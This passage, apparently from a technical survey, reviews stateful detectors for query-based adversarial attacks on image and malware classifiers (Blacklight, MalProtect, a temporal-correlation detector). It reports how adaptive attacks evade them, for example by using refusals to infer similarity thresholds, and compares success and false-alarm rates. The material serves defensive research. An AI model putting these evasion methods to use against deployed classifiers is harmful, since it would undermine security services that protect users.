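Both repeated attempts and most query attacks involve many similar inputs. A service that stores earlier queries can look for this pattern. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner argued that researchers had studied only defences that handle each input separately. Their detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and cancels the account if they are too close to it. The detector doesn't address transfer attacks, so they proposed combining it with a defence that does.

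An attacker can get around limits on one account by opening several. Blacklight, a later detector, therefore compares queries from all users. It converts groups of pixels into short codes and refuses an image that shares too many codes with an earlier one. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) repeated the standard tests and reported a 0% success rate for ordinary query attacks against Blacklight.

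They then designed attacks that took the detector into account. Because the service refuses queries that are too similar to earlier ones, the attacker can use the refusals to estimate how far apart queries have to be and adjust the search. This is much like inferring Morphence's budget from its changes of label, because in both cases the attacker can work out a setting that the defence relies on by observing how it behaves.

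Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks in this way and tested them on four detectors, using three image datasets and one of industrial malware. For every combination of detector and dataset they tried, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time or more. The detectors made attacks take more queries. One targeted attack on CIFAR10 took about 1,500 queries with Blacklight and about 900 without it. At online services' prices, the extra queries cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, a targeted attack on ImageNet that used only labels, they cost about $18.

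Changing the detectors' settings helped little. When the researchers made Blacklight more sensitive, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When they combined Blacklight with another detector, the attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. They also considered having the service return random labels instead of refusing suspicious queries. This would hide the detector better, but a random label can itself be the misclassification the attacker wants, even for an unaltered image.

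*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. A detector that treats more distant queries as similar catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary users.

Later attacks have continued to evade Blacklight. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes an attack that uses only labels and randomly varies its queries to avoid detection. Blacklight detected one competing attack 95% of the time and the others every time. The paper also includes tests on online services. Such tests can show that a working service is vulnerable, but they provide little evidence about moving-target defences because an outsider usually can't tell which defences a service uses.

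### Using the order of the answers

Similarity between queries isn't enough to distinguish an attack from a security camera that keeps sending nearly identical pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the order of the model's answers to separate the two. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to drift. Lee, Fang and Chang expect this probability to vary without a trend for ordinary pictures.

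Their detector first groups similar queries, using hidden random choices that make the comparison harder to reverse-engineer. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, a statistical test checks whether successive probabilities are correlated. The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of each attack with thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. These are the averages over five attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR10, attacks caught | CIFAR10, false alarms | ImageNet, attacks caught | ImageNet, false alarms |
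| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false-alarm rate is over a hundred times higher here than the 0.2% that Feng and colleagues measured, mainly because of the camera stills. A detector's false-alarm rate therefore depends heavily on what legitimate users send. The paper defines this rate inconsistently, as a share of benign queries and as a share of flagged ones, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

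Lee and colleagues report that their method withstands the adaptive attack from 2023. That attack was designed to avoid similarity checks, and an attack that also disguised the trend in the probabilities would be a harder test.

### Detection in front of a moving-target defence

Rashid and Such had recommended combining moving-target defences with detection, and they tested this in *MalProtect*. Before each program reaches the classifier, their detector compares it with the last 10,000 queries from all users and with the training data. It computes scores for signs of an attack, such as an unusually small distance to an earlier query or an unusually large number of features. A small model then combines the scores into a decision.

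If the detector suspects an attack, the service answers "malicious", which the classifier might have answered anyway. The attacker gets no separate refusal to learn from. But a legitimate user whose program triggers the detector gets a wrong label.

The researchers placed MalProtect and three older types of detector in front of six classifiers, including Morphence and StratDef. The table gives the evasion rate of the informed attacker's query attack, averaged over the classifiers:

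| Detector | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR | DREBIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| Number of differing features | 57.5% | 43.8% | 71.3% |
| PRADA, distribution of distances | 46.9% | 19.3% | 62% |
| Distance to the nearest queries | 37.5% | 50.3% | 69.9% |
| MalProtect | 13% | 5% | 6% |

The first and last rows describe MalProtect's best case, which somewhat favours it in the comparison with the older detectors, but the gap is large on every dataset. MalProtect typically detected the attack after two to six queries. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to that of the classifier it protected, while PRADA wrongly flagged many benign programs on nearly all the datasets.

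The score that most influences the detector's decisions measures how unusual a program looks compared with the training data, not how it relates to earlier queries. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from recognising odd programs individually. This might become less reliable as legitimate software changes, and the researchers note that the detector may need regular maintenance.

Rashid and Such also designed an attack for someone who knows exactly how MalProtect works. It changes fewer features at a time and removes some of them, so that the queries look ordinary and differ more from one another. The attack did not significantly raise the evasion rate. However, they ran it only on the Android datasets and only with an adversarially trained network behind the detector. The test therefore does not show how Morphence or StratDef would fare behind MalProtect against an attacker who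 knew about both the detector and the model pool.
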